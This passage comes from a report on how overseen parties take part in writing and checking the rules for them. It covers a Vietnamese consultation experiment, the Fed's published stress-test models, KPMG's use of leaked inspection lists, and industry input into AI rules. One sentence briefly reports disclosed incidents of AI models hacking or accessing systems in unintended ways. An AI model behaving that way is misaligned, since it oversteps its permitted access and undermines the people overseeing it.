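- 388 firms only watched a video about the association's general work on draft regulations

About 13 months later, the association offered each firm a free visit from a chemical safety expert, who would give advice and judge how well the firm complied. Of the firms it reached, 830 took part in a second interview, but 38% of these then refused to let the expert into the factory.

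Firms that had been consulted were about nine percentage points more likely to let the expert in than firms that had only received information. The share of consulted firms that agreed officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them rose from 50% to 73%, compared with 52% to 69% among the other firms. Information alone did not increase access or compliance.

The evidence that consultation improved safety is less convincing. Average compliance was 40% among consulted firms, 35% among informed firms and 36% in the third group. After statistical adjustment, consultation added 5.5 percentage points compared with information alone. But Malesky and Taussig counted every firm that refused entry as complying with none of the clauses. Firms that let the expert in complied with 61% of the relevant clauses on average, so a nine-point rise in the share of firms granting access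 would by itself add about 5.5 points to average compliance, even if no factory had become safer.

The researchers argue that a firm that keeps an expert out is probably hiding something. Their result remains statistically significant if the refusing firms complied with no more than about 32% of the clauses. In districts where nearly every firm let an expert in, the estimated effect was similar, at 5.7 points, but with only 207 firms it could easily be due to chance.

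Access is valuable to an oversight body even if compliance does not change, because an inspector who gets in can find problems. The access result is also more reliable, since it does not depend on guesses about what inspectors could not see. However, the researchers had not listed access as an outcome in the plan they registered in advance, so the result should be tested again in another experiment.

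The experiment also provides the best evidence that consultation can increase compliance even when firms' comments don't change the regulation. Experts judged that 72% of the consulted firms had offered nothing specific enough to change it. When the researchers left out the firms that had made useful comments, along with similar firms in the other groups, the estimated effects of consultation were larger.

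### Why a large company may react differently

The Vietnamese results were strongest among small and medium-sized firms, which rarely have a say in policy there. In a 2016 survey of private firms in Vietnam, 61% said the state favoured large, elite companies. A multinational with a lobbying office expects officials to consult it and may notice only when they don't, but the owners of a small factory may be pleasantly surprised when someone visits to ask what they think.

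In a small firm, the person officials listen to is often the person who decides whether to comply. The research teams in Vietnam met the chief executive at 64% of the firms. In a large company, a lobbyist may attend the hearing while a lawyer advises on the rule, a finance director approves the money and an engineer in another country does the work. If fairness affects only managers who deal directly with regulators, as the survey by Rorie and colleagues suggests, a courteous hearing may have no effect on the engineer.

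An organisation can also lose goodwill when the person who felt it leaves. In Australia, 103 of the 341 nursing homes that inspectors revisited had changed managers in less than two years.

When the people running an organisation resent a penalty, they can pass it on to residents, workers or customers, whereas an angry individual might simply refuse to cooperate. The director of an American nursing home trade association told Makkai and Braithwaite that an owner who thinks a fine unfair will pay it by "cutting the meat and eggs expenditure" and blame the officials.

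Fairness can still matter to companies, because people run them. In a 1993 American study, Allan Lind and colleagues looked at representatives of companies whose lawsuits had gone to arbitration. Those who thought the procedure fair were more likely to accept the arbitrator's award instead of going to trial. But accepting a single award is easier than keeping to a costly rule for years while competitors may be breaking it. Consulting a large company may improve its compliance, but the evidence doesn't justify inspecting it less.

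### When nobody seems to be listening

Organisations may comply less if they are consulted and ignored than if they are not consulted. Malesky and Taussig (2017), in *The Danger of Not Listening to Firms*, studied mostly small and medium-sized Vietnamese firms and found that taking part in designing a regulation was associated with better compliance only if the firm thought the government responded to its input. Firms that took part but saw no response were less likely to comply than firms that had not taken part.

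This seems to conflict with the experiment, in which firms responded well although few had influenced anything. But about three months or more after its visit, every consulted firm received a report that described how the draft had changed and answered some of the comments. Perhaps firms can accept that officials rejected their advice, or used somebody else's, if they can see that officials read their comments. The report alone made no difference to firms that had not been consulted.

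The experiment could not show how much the government's reply mattered. The researchers had planned to vary the government's responsiveness at random, but dropped the idea because too few firms made substantive comments. The finding about unresponsive governments may also reflect firms' existing attitudes, since a firm that dislikes regulation may both ignore the rules and complain that nobody listens.

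Still, a regulator can easily tell firms what it did with their comments, which should be less work than rewriting the rule. Showing firms that it is paying attention may be harder through a website. Taussig and Malesky, in *Will going digital impact the potential of 'notice-and-comment' in developing countries*, doubt that consultation would still improve compliance if it moved entirely online. In their experiment, a visitor sat down with the firms and asked about each clause.

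A regulator might be tempted to fake this kind of attention after it has already decided. *The Limits of Procedural Justice* warns that tactics which help police gain compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as evidence that they work. Consultation needs both too. If firms obey because they wrongly believe that officials considered their views, the regulator has deceived them, and they will probably be harder to persuade once they find out.

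## Oversight bodies that shared tests, schedules or findings

Official records sometimes explain how a particular warning leaked or why an agency published its test, which surveys and experiments seldom do. The oversight bodies below let the parties they were checking see their tests, schedules, daily work or draft findings, except in one case, where a body's own staff leaked the information.

Like the Southwest affair, each case shows that something can happen, but not how often. Few show what would have happened otherwise. Most of the cases are on record because somebody complained, so they may make sharing look more dangerous than it usually is.

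### Publishing the bank stress test

Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, US law has required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, to test every year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. The Fed checks whether each bank has enough capital, which is roughly the money its shareholders would lose before its depositors and other creditors lost anything.

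The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how the Fed stress-tests banks. The Fed invents a recession, with rising unemployment and falling incomes, and feeds it into 21 models together with each bank's data. The models project the bank's revenue, losses and capital over nine quarters. They assume its balance sheet stays the same, so a bank cannot pass by planning to lend less.

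Since 2020 the result has helped to set each bank's capital requirement. The Fed takes the fall in the bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, from the start of the test to its lowest point, and adds four quarters of planned dividends. If the ratio falls from 12% to 9% and the dividends come to 0.5% of those assets, the bank needs a buffer of 3.5% on top of its minimum. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point equals $10 billion of capital, so banks care a great deal about the details of the models.

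For years the Fed gave banks the scenario only once it was final, and described the models in general terms. In 2019 it published more about their structure and main variables, but not enough for a bank to predict its result accurately. In a 2013 speech, Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, had given one reason for withholding the details. He warned that if banks had the Fed's models, they might stop building good ones of their own, leading to a "model monoculture" in which the whole system had the same blind spots.

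Banks complained that their requirements jumped from year to year and that they had no real chance to object. On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comment on its models and scenarios, citing changes in administrative law. Banking and business groups sued the next day, arguing that the Administrative Procedure Act already required the Fed to take comments on both, according to their statement on Mondo Visione, a financial news site. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that it had taken a lawsuit to make the board act, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Fed's announcement came before the suit, which suggests that the threat of a suit mattered more than the suit itself.

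In October 2025 the Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models. It proposed to invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models, and to answer substantive comments before making such a change. It expected academics, analysts and banks to find faults in the models, and banks to plan better once they understood their requirements. Waller (2025), a Fed governor who supported the proposals, added in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the changes would build confidence in the fairness of the process, which is the usual argument from procedural legitimacy.

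Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would adjust their holdings to do better on the test. They could buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, make their balance sheets look safer for a short time, or take out temporary hedges that would be hard to maintain in a real crisis.

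Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 10% in a recession, but the Fed's model predicts a loss of only 6% for one of them. A bank that has read the model can hold more of the loans whose risk is underestimated, and so needs less capital for the same risk. If other banks do the same, the whole system becomes dependent on those loans. The model's error would do less damage if nobody outside the Fed knew about it.

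Barr also expected that each round of comments would tend to weaken the test, because banks would object to whatever raised their requirements and keep quiet about risks the models missed. This fear is reasonable, since most of the significant changes that EPA made to its air pollution rules after the comment period weakened them. But academics and other outsiders can now look for the errors that banks would not mention.

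An agency can withdraw a proposed rule, but the Fed cannot take back what banks have learned about its models. Barr objected that the Fed had published the details before asking whether it should. English judges applying the Gunning principles would probably have objected too, because the decision to publish was no longer at a formative stage.

The Fed proposed changing the models as well as publishing them. Barr calculated that the new models of credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Fed thought a new revenue model would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relied on banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, which gave banks a reason to be optimistic.

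Neither side could say how much gaming there would be. Barr said the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. The dispute therefore rested on arguments about incentives, although the evidence on how nursing homes and polluters respond to advance knowledge supports Barr.

Consultation also took time. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that had been through public comment. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* because the old buffers no longer reflected the banks' risks.

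The 2026 test covered 32 banks. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this was the smallest decline since the 2020 reform. Barr had warned in February that changes to the models were making the test less severe. That could explain the small decline, but so could healthier banks or a milder scenario.

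The board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules were close to the proposals, according to 鲍's article on a Chinese financial news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. But Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two new provisions came from public comments.

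From 2028 the Fed will base the buffer on the average of a bank's last two results. It expects the reforms to reduce the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone would halve the swings if each year's result were unrelated to the last, because the average moves by only half the difference between the newest result and the one that drops out. So the Fed could have given banks much of the stability they wanted without showing them the models.

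The Fed has kept some defences against gaming. Banks with large trading businesses will face two sets of market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. The Fed also records their trading positions on a different date each year, and the 2025 proposal widened the period from which it can choose that date.

As of December 2026, banks can read the models and comment on the scenarios, but no buffer yet reflects the new averaging. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, thinks the stress tests are increasingly hollow, and that the Fed should stop setting requirements with them and use them flexibly to find weaknesses. FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes* reports that Barr had earlier recommended separating the results from binding requirements. This seems a promising compromise, because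 a bank has a fair claim to see the formula that sets its capital requirement but a much weaker claim to see a test used only to find what could go wrong.

### Leaked inspection plans at KPMG

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It selects some of a firm's audits, tells the firm in advance which ones, and examines the workpapers, where the auditors record what they checked and concluded. This notice does little harm once the firm has locked the workpapers, because nobody can then improve them.

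KPMG is one of the four largest accounting firms. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it reviewed, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order in which KPMG admitted the facts, describes how the firm responded.

KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board team that inspected the firm. Sweet arrived in May 2015 with confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for selecting audits. KPMG had already hired a consultant to predict the 2016 inspections, and Sweet passed on the selection criteria. KPMG could legitimately have predicted inspections from public information, just as a nursing home may guess when its next inspection is due.

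The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the workpapers for all but two of the audits on it. Staff could still prepare better answers to the inspectors' questions.

The next leak came early enough for KPMG to act on it. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who was angry about missing a promotion, called Cynthia Holder, a former colleague at KPMG, and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on them, but auditing standards at the time gave firms 45 days to assemble the final file. Senior staff used this period to review the workpapers for seven banks and suggest revisions. One partner concealed the purpose by telling colleagues that the work was part of a routine review of 35 bank audits.

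The inspectors had often criticised KPMG's audits of loan-loss allowances, the money banks set aside for loans that may go bad. In 2016 they did not criticise its audits of the general allowance, and they singled out two of the audits Sweet had reviewed as especially good. After the PCAOB learned of the leak, it inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in how KPMG had audited the allowance in six of them.

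If each of the seven reviewed audits had carried the same 60% risk, the chance of seven clean results would have been about one in 600. The comparison is rough, since the replacement audits covered different banks and the inspectors may have been stricter after the scandal. But one of the partners involved, Thomas Whittle, worried that the deficiencies would return, and be hard to explain, if KPMG could not get the list again the next year.

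KPMG got the list in February 2017, when Wada supplied 47 names while the audits were still going on. When Sweet asked what to do with it, David Middendorf, a senior partner, replied that it was "information that's too good not to use". But one of the partners Sweet warned became suspicious and raised concerns. KPMG's management reported the matter to the PCAOB before anyone changed the relevant workpapers.

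A warning during an audit that it will be inspected can improve that audit, because the staff can still do more work. But inspectors look at a few dozen audits to judge how the firm conducts the rest. If the firm puts its best people on the audits it knows will be inspected, the sample no longer represents the others, and investors who rely on KPMG's other audits would get false reassurance.

KPMG paid $50 million to settle, according to the law firm Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). The sum also covered a separate scandal in which auditors shared answers to internal training exams. KPMG agreed to hire an independent consultant, and it now locks its electronic workpapers within two business days of issuing a report. The shorter deadline leaves hardly any time to alter a finished audit using a leaked list, even if nobody discovers the leak.

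The criminal cases were less successful. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada in 2019, and the court sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. Holder pleaded guilty and served eight months. But the wire fraud charges depended on the inspection plans being "property", and in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information of this sort is not property. The courts then vacated the convictions or dismissed the charges against all six people, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). A specific ban on tip-offs, like the one that protects OSHA's workplace inspections, would have avoided the question of property.

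The PCAOB (2022) also fined Scott Marcello, KPMG's former head of audit, $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved. That was the largest penalty it had ever imposed on an individual in a settled case.

### Examiners with desks inside the bank

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the Fed that supervises many Wall Street firms, had examiners working inside the largest banks. An inspector who works on the premises all year sees things that a visitor would miss, but may also grow close to the people under inspection.

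In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, invited David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how the bank dealt with systemic risk, as Beim (2014) told the Senate. Beim's 27-page report described a culture in which managers sought consensus and successive layers of review watered down findings. Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, quotes the report's conclusion that a number of people thought supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks". Examiners were also afraid of making mistakes or contradicting their superiors.

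One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The remark appeared in a footnote, and Beim refused senior officers' request to remove it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

The report does not prove regulatory capture by the strict test that Carpenter and Moss propose. It records what staff believed, but does not show that the banks deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. Some of the problems it describes, such as fear of superiors, could arise in an agency that had no contact with bankers. But Dudley commissioned the report and gave Beim free access, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of a hostile critic.

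The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says that her superiors pressed her to soften this finding and that the New York Fed fired her in May 2012 for refusing. CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014) adds that she saw herself as following Beim's recommendations.

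Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In one recording, a senior Fed official calls a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The examiners asked Goldman about the deal but did not stop it. This could have been deference, or proper restraint by officials who had no legal ground to intervene.

The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had fired Segarra entirely because of her performance. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014, and an appeals court upheld the decision. The statute protecting whistleblowers required a breach of a law or regulation, and the judge held that the guidance Segarra accused Goldman of breaching was neither. The court therefore never decided why the New York Fed had fired her.

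At a U.S. Senate hearing in November 2014 (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), Dudley said that a bank supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. The comparison partly explains the dispute, because a fire warden needs to be on good terms with the people in the building, while Segarra's supporters wanted supervisors to act more like police officers.

The recordings show how a few examiners at Goldman talked to each other over several months. They cannot show whether teams at other banks behaved the same way, or whether visiting examiners would have been tougher on Goldman.

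### The seven-year limit at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, and has long limited each inspector's stay at one site to seven years. Its regulations require the owner to provide an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Everyone at the plant knows that it has a resident inspector, but the regulations forbid staff to announce the inspector's arrival in any part of it unless the inspector asks them to.

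Limiting how long examiners stay guards against friendships that grow over years, but it would not have prevented the capture that the supervisor saw set in within three weeks. If new examiners learn deference from their own managers, rotation replaces one deferential examiner with another.

Oversight bodies also lose knowledge when they rotate staff. The Fed's inspector general reported in 2014 that New York examiners had planned to examine the JPMorgan unit that later lost more than $6 billion in the "London Whale" trades, but had not done so. A 2011 reorganisation of the supervisory staff contributed to this, because much of the team's knowledge of the unit left with the people who moved.

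Resident inspectors can miss serious problems too. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, which workers discovered only in March 2002. The Commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The owner argued for more time, and the two sides compromised on mid-February. The Commission's inspector general later concluded that a desire to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision. Officials at headquarters agreed to the delay, so shorter postings for resident inspectors would not have prevented it.

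The seven-year rule is a sensible precaution against one gradual kind of capture, and it is easy to check. A regulator that relies on it would still need people based outside the plant to review what the resident inspectors find and what its headquarters decides to do about it.

### Draft reports and government auditors

As in EU cartel cases, it is safer to let a party see the findings than the test or the date. Government auditors routinely share their findings with the agencies they audit. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) normally sends an agency a draft report and gives it seven to 30 days to comment. The final report usually includes the agency's written comments and GAO's response.

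The procedure is mainly meant to catch errors. An official may point out that a table double-counts a programme or that the auditors have misread a contract. The auditors correct the draft if they agree and explain why if they don't. Readers can see the argument, which is useful when an agency rejects a recommendation.

Draft review also lets the agency lobby for softer language. American law has two good defences against this. An agency gets more than 30 days to comment only if GAO accepts that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate, and GAO need not wait for late comments. If GAO significantly changes a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of an agency's comments, it must disclose and explain the change.

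The second defence matters more, because without a record of the change, nobody outside could tell whether a sentence was cut from the draft as a correction or as a concession. The record lets a member of Congress ask whether the agency produced new evidence or merely complained.

The PCAOB also gives audit firms at least 30 days to comment on a draft inspection report, so KPMG could have contested its bad results without stealing the schedule.

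In Britain, the National Audit Office goes somewhat further and tries to agree the facts with the government department before it publishes. This spares Parliament's Public Accounts Committee from spending its hearings on disputes about what happened. But a department that has to agree to the facts has more bargaining power than one that may only comment on them, and it can use that power to slow publication or remove an awkward detail. This is closer to joint drafting than to consultation, at least for the factual parts.

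### Maxwellisation and its delays

British public inquiries have a version of draft review named after the publisher Robert Maxwell. In 1971 government inspectors who had investigated one of Maxwell's companies reported that he could not be relied on to run a public company properly. Maxwell sued, arguing that they should have shown him their criticisms before publishing them.

Maxwell lost his case in 1974, when the Court of Appeal held that the inspectors had to put the substance of the allegations to him while they were taking evidence, but did not have to put their provisional conclusions to him afterwards. Inquiries nevertheless adopted the practice he had demanded, partly out of fairness and partly to avoid being sued. It became known as Maxwellisation.

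The practice later became compulsory for inquiries under the Inquiries Act 2005. Under the Inquiry Rules 2006, a report must not include explicit or significant criticism of a person unless the chair has first sent that person a warning letter and given them a reasonable opportunity to respond.

The best-known complaint about delay concerns the Iraq Inquiry under John Chilcot, which the government set up in 2009 outside the 2005 Act. The inquiry finished its public hearings in 2011, received the last responses from people facing criticism in August 2015, and published its report in July 2016. Relatives of soldiers killed in the war were furious, and many blamed Maxwellisation, which accounted for only part of the delay. The inquiry had also argued at length with the government about which documents it could publish, including notes from Tony Blair to George W. Bush, and could not send out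 its criticisms until this was settled. Chilcot defended Maxwellisation as essential to the report's accuracy and completeness as well as its fairness.

Financial regulators had similar trouble with their report on HBOS, a British bank that nearly collapsed in 2008. They began work on it in 2012 and published it in November 2015, after a long exchange with the people and firms they criticised. By then seven years had passed since the events, which made the lessons less timely and any enforcement harder.

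The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which had been pressing for the HBOS report, commissioned a legal review of the practice from Andrew Green and other barristers. *A Review of Maxwellisation*, published in 2016, concluded that fairness does not always require an inquiry to show people its draft criticisms. An inquiry may often publish without asking again if it has already put the substance of a criticism to someone who had a proper chance to answer. The Court of Appeal had said something close to this more than forty years earlier.

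A House of Lords committee had reached a similar view in 2014, when it recommended letting the chair of a statutory inquiry decide whether warning letters are necessary. The chair could then skip the letter for a minister whom the inquiry's lawyers had questioned for two days, but send one to a junior official whose name came up only in documents.

It is difficult to tell from Chilcot or HBOS how much Maxwellisation improves a report. The drafts and responses are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot count the errors it corrected or the justified criticisms it softened. But everyone can see the delay, so the practice probably looks worse than it is. British inquiries could adopt GAO's remedies by setting a fixed deadline for responses and publishing a note of any significant change that resulted. They would need to word the note carefully, since describing a withdrawn criticism could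 do the same harm as publishing it.

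## How AI companies take part in writing the rules for them

The companies that develop the most capable AI models have had a say in most of the early rules about them. In Europe, independent experts wrote the text and companies commented on each draft. New York's legislature passed a bill that the governor renegotiated after companies objected. In Washington, the head of one company circulated the first draft of a pledge that the president signed.

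### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most powerful models, for example, must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act gives little detail on how. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026.

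The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, but the text was written by 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who together chaired four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, copyright holders and campaigners, joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March and took comments on each. They finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The process followed the Gunning principles well, since people could comment while the text was still changing and could see in the next draft how the chairs had handled their comments.

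Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which the AI Office justified by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to the providers. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this was privileged access. They said that most other participants sat in large online meetings where they had little chance to speak. The complaint has some force even though everyone could send written comments, because a company in a small workshop can find out which of its arguments the chairs doubt and respond to those doubts immediately.

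The defence of the workshops is that only providers know what is feasible. A rule that tells a company to run a test nobody knows how to run is useless, and a provider can point this out quickly. The published drafts make it possible to see some of what changed:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess (December 2024) | Not among them, though signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks |
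| Training data collected by others | Signatories would make reasonable efforts to learn whether the collectors had respected websites' opt-outs (March 2025) | No such measure |
| Commitments on systemic risk | 16 (March 2025) | 10 |

The last row means little, because the chairs merged several commitments. The other two changes favoured providers, but providers did not get everything. The March draft had made it optional to consider a wider range of risks, including discrimination, and several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested. The final text again required signatories to consider those risks, although it did not restore discrimination to the main list.

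The drafts show what changed but not who persuaded the chairs. The US government had also lobbied against the Code, and the chairs may have thought that other EU laws deal with discrimination better. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that the industry's own actions caused the shift, which the drafts don't provide.

Access to the workshops did not guarantee that a company would accept the Code. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was entitled to the same workshops as the other providers but refused to sign at all, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

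### A pledge that a signatory drafted

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

The idea for the pledge came from a conversation involving Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before a White House lunch, where Huang gathered support among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had helped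 shape the text.

This goes further than the joint drafting used in negotiated rulemaking, because one of the overseen parties wrote the first version. According to these accounts, only company heads and officials had a say. The process took about a week, compared with more than nine months for the European Code. Without a public draft, outsiders cannot trace what the officials changed. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

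The text asks each company for what it calls four layers of controls and audits, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
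- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the teams and receives the auditors' reports

These are sensible requests. The first layer also covers models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. A company that has just had such an incident probably knows better than any official which control failed.

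Supporters and critics of the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI mostly agree that it is a move towards self-regulation. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, under President Biden, objects to it because it relies on companies to police themselves. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she recalls that social media companies made the same promise a decade ago, and blames innumerable harms on the lack of checks that followed.

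The companies had routes to the president besides expertise. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a signatory of the Accord, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. That does not show that the donation bought anything, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the same text even though Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes him as a bogeyman of Trump's political movement.

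### Standards, auditors and breaches

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which Trump had set up in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. SpaceX now appears in the list of companies in place of xAI, which it has absorbed. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the schedule:

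| What each company has promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that watches over model safety | December 2026 |
| An outside auditor, hired | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | January 2027 |

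The companies will write the minimum standards themselves. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the signatories to "having in place minimum internal standards", and no official has to approve them. Under the Accord, the companies will also meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may agree on a common text.

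A company can hardly break a promise to meet a standard that it writes itself. Suppose one company requires its staff to investigate every monitoring alert within an hour, while another requires them to look at a sample once a month. Both would have kept their promise to have a minimum standard by 31 January.

Each company also chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that the report leaves out the main risks. Desai has a commercial interest in this argument, because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors. But the gap is real, since the text quoted in Free Press Journal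 requires only that the auditor be independent.

American public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors' work. The Accord has nothing comparable. It also sets no date for finishing the first audit, as Stan notes, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet the deadline even if no audit took place for months.

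The Accord sets no penalty for a breach. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A committee of each company's own board will review its compliance, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for these committees to meet by the end of January.

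A company could still get into legal trouble over what it tells the public. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it has opened a broad investigation of AI companies that covers possible deception. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, argues in the article *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that voluntary safety statements could become evidence in that investigation. A company that announced an independent audit and never commissioned one would be taking a risk. But this risk gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to prove false.

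The FTC is also fairly close to the Accord. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*), is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. Khan doubts that the agency would act against the president's wishes. An official who helped negotiate a commitment may well want companies to keep it, but may also be reluctant to announce that it has failed.

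The task force has so far asked companies for information more than it has told them what to do. It has warned them that it will not tolerate delays in reporting incidents, and one of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, is building a system for such reports (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its first formal meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and said it would engage with developers throughout its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

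That meeting started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The companies' own standards are due twelve days before it ends. Officials will therefore have a finished industry text when they decide whether the government needs its own, and adopting a text is usually easier than writing a different one. Sweden's energy regulator was in a similar position when it drew on the electricity distributors' standard.

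### New York's bill before and after

State law offers a clearer comparison because legislatures publish their bills. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Technology companies, trade groups and investors objected, partly because separate rules in every state would be costly to follow. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing much of the bill with text modelled on SB 53, a California law signed that September. After negotiating with the bill's sponsors, Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it.

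| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban, but companies must publish a safety framework and follow it |
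| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban on unreasonable risk was the strongest part of the bill, because it would have let the state judge a company's safeguards inadequate. Under the agreed version, the main question is whether a company followed its own framework. The largest fine for a first violation is now at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

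Not every change helped companies. The state gained a specialised office, and the deadline for reporting incidents is still much shorter than California's, which is generally 15 days.

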